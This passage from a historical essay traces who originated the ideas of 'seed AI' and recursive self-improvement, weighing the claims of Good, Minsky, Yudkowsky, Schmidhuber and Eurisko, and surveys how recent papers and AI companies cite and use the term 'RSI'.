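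Commenters on LessWrong had argued about the same point years before. One thought it odd that Wikipedia called Yudkowsky the originator of "Seed AI theory" when he had only coined the term. Another replied that the "theory" was probably something in Yudkowsky's own writings, so he had indeed originated it, and suggested treating the Wikipedia article largely as marketing for his institute.

The objector named two rival sources for the concept, Good's 1965 paper and Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Ventus*. In the novel, people build a machine that knows how to build a machine smarter than itself. That machine builds another, and the machines soon make things that the first one's makers don't recognise. Also in the novel, researchers with modest grants launch "Wind seeds" at a fraction of the speed of light, and the intelligences that grow from them turn out very differently from what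 anyone expected.

*Ventus* came out in 2000, two years after Yudkowsky's announcement. Schroeder may have written those passages earlier, but an unpublished manuscript can't establish that the idea was already in circulation. The content also doesn't fit the idea of seed AI very well. The chain of machines is Good's argument in fictional form, and in the passages the objector quoted, the seeds grow and evolve but don't read or rewrite their own code. Another commenter made much the same point, that "seed AI" means a method of getting to general AI from something less, not just any AI that grows from something like a seed.

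Good's claim is much stronger, because he had the idea of machines designing better machines decades before Yudkowsky wrote anything. If that is the whole concept of seed AI, Yudkowsky contributed only the name, but Good's designer starts above human level, and Good never described a program that rewrites its own instructions. Minsky's 1966 article is better evidence against Yudkowsky's originality than either of the objector's examples, because it had already linked rapid self-improvement to a program's understanding of itself.

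### The case for more than a name

Yudkowsky's best claim to have contributed more than a name comes from an argument on the mailing list in September 1998. A critic pointed out that human intelligence had been growing for a long time, much of it in social organisation, and thought this history was relevant to AI. The critic argued that smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they try the easy, valuable ones first, so the remaining ones get harder.

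Yudkowsky replied that this kind of growth had a different structure. He described evolution improving humans as "A" being optimised by "B". If people took control of their own genes, A would be optimised by B, which would be optimised by A. A seed AI is "C" being optimised by "C". He thought this would change the whole course of its growth, making past human progress a poor guide to it.

This account of what makes seed AI different is more exact than any passage in Good, and it explains why Yudkowsky cared about self-rewriting code in particular. In 2002, he used a similar distinction to define "weak" self-improvement, in which an outside process makes the improvements without becoming more powerful itself. Samuel's checkers program is a simple example, because the rule it used to adjust its weights stayed the same however well it played. Anyone can use this test to classify real programs,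 which they couldn't do with a name alone.

The distinction had precedents. In 1959 Good defined learning that improves the method of learning, and in 1987 Schmidhuber tried to build it. Yudkowsky added a forecast based on the distinction. He also guessed that the threshold lay at the understanding of architecture, which was specific enough that it could be proved wrong.

Still, the letters prove less than he wanted, because the answer depends on what C includes. The computer industry uses its own chips to design better chips, so if C stands for the industry and its machines, C has been optimising C for decades at a fairly steady pace.

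The critic also asked what Yudkowsky based his predictions on, if not comparison with other kinds of growth. Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the seed AI himself and was explaining how he expected it to work. He said nature has no self-enhancing intelligences to compare it with, and predicted a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks. As the designer, he could say what he meant by a seed AI, but he had never built one and so had no special authority on how fast one would improve.

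Yudkowsky later gave Good much of the credit. He attributed the term "intelligence explosion" to Good on his website. In a paper on AI and global risk from around 2006, he named recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason to think an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, and cited Good's 1965 paper immediately after the phrase. He credited Good with more than Good had written, because the AI in Yudkowsky's explanation rewrites its own cognitive functions.

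### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Schmidhuber (2017) centres his account of the history on his own work. In these slides, from January 2017, he described Good's argument as "informal remarks" on an intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement. He then listed his own "concrete algorithms" for it, from 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003, and called his diploma thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI".

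The Technical University of Munich's catalogue confirms that Schmidhuber's thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, exists and dates from 1987. Judging by the title, he was not yet using the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In a later technical report, *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, he called his approach "incremental self-improvement". The 2017 slides apply the newer label to work he had originally described differently. That is legitimate if the work fits the label, but it is not evidence of who coined the phrase.

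Schmidhuber's thesis included experiments with a language that could extend itself, but he conceded in the abstract that they did not show concrete cases of self-reference. He thought the available computers were clearly too weak to make the kind he wanted likely to emerge within a reasonable time, and he described the work as more inspiring than practical. These concessions don't refute a claim to the first design, but they do mean that the thesis can't be cited as a demonstration.

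Eurisko is a stronger reason to doubt that Schmidhuber's thesis was the first concrete design. By 1983 Lenat had published an account of Eurisko as a running program in which heuristics revised other heuristics, and sometimes themselves. Schmidhuber could reply that his scheme was more systematic, because it applied the same evolutionary process at successive levels, while Eurisko relied on Lenat's interventions each morning. That difference would make his thesis only the first design of a particular kind.

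Schmidhuber's claim for Gödel machines is narrower and easier to accept. In *Gödel Machines*, he calls them the first "mathematically rigorous" general problem solvers that are fully self-referential and self-improving, and neither Eurisko nor Yudkowsky's early texts contain proofs. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) makes an even safer claim, that the thesis was *his* first publication on learning to learn.

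### Whom writers cite in 2025 and 2026

Good gets most of the credit in recent research papers. Nine of them from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice but are far too few to measure it. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 alone.

All nine papers cite or quote Good's 1965 argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses his paragraph to introduce self-improvement, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) dates the idea "at least" to him. The qualifier is wise because Good had described an intelligence explosion in his IBM lecture by 1959. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) traces the idea from Good through Vinge to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote popular books about accelerating technology. *Humanity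 in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, traces it from Good to Bostrom.

Only two of the nine also name Yudkowsky when they explain where the idea came from. Forethought credits Good with the idea and Yudkowsky with the term. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Yudkowsky a larger role, saying he "codified" recursive self-improvement as improvement in a system's *capacity to improve* rather than in its performance on a task. This fairly describes his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. The paper also calls the Gödel machine the strictest mathematical version of the idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* agrees with Schmidhuber that Good had a vision but no formal framework, and cites Schmidhuber for much of its early history.

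Several writers credit Good with the idea of a machine that redesigns itself, which he didn't quite have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says he warned that a machine could "redesign itself" in a rapid cycle, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* similarly describes a machine redesigning itself better than human engineers could. A newsletter article, *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), makes the same mistake and also wrongly places Yudkowsky's institute, an independent organisation, at UC Berkeley. These accounts seem to leave little for Yudkowsky to have added. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more accurate, noting that Good's feedback process need not involve a single program rewriting its own code.

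The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has moved towards Good's original idea. Forethought uses the term both for an AI that improves its own files and for one that builds a new system. Cunningham's collection includes a definition from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that applies the term to an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. "Seed AI" has not spread in the same way, and appears in the collection only in Yudkowsky's entry.

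Several people made the idea widely known. Vinge's 1993 essay brought Good's paragraph to readers who would never have found the original. Yudkowsky then wrote about self-improving AI for years with his institute's support. The institute's 2013 edition of his debate with Hanson introduces him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement", though the institute was also his employer. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" was still fairly obscure. In March 2013 someone nominated Wikipedia's article on it for deletion, and according to Wikipedia's *Talk:Recursive self-improvement* the editors reached no consensus. Bostrom used the phrase in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

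AI companies have also taken up the term. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* mentions start-ups named Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had published an article about "RSI" without explaining the abbreviation. He thought "RSI" was becoming the company's new "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the term it had used for years to describe its goal.
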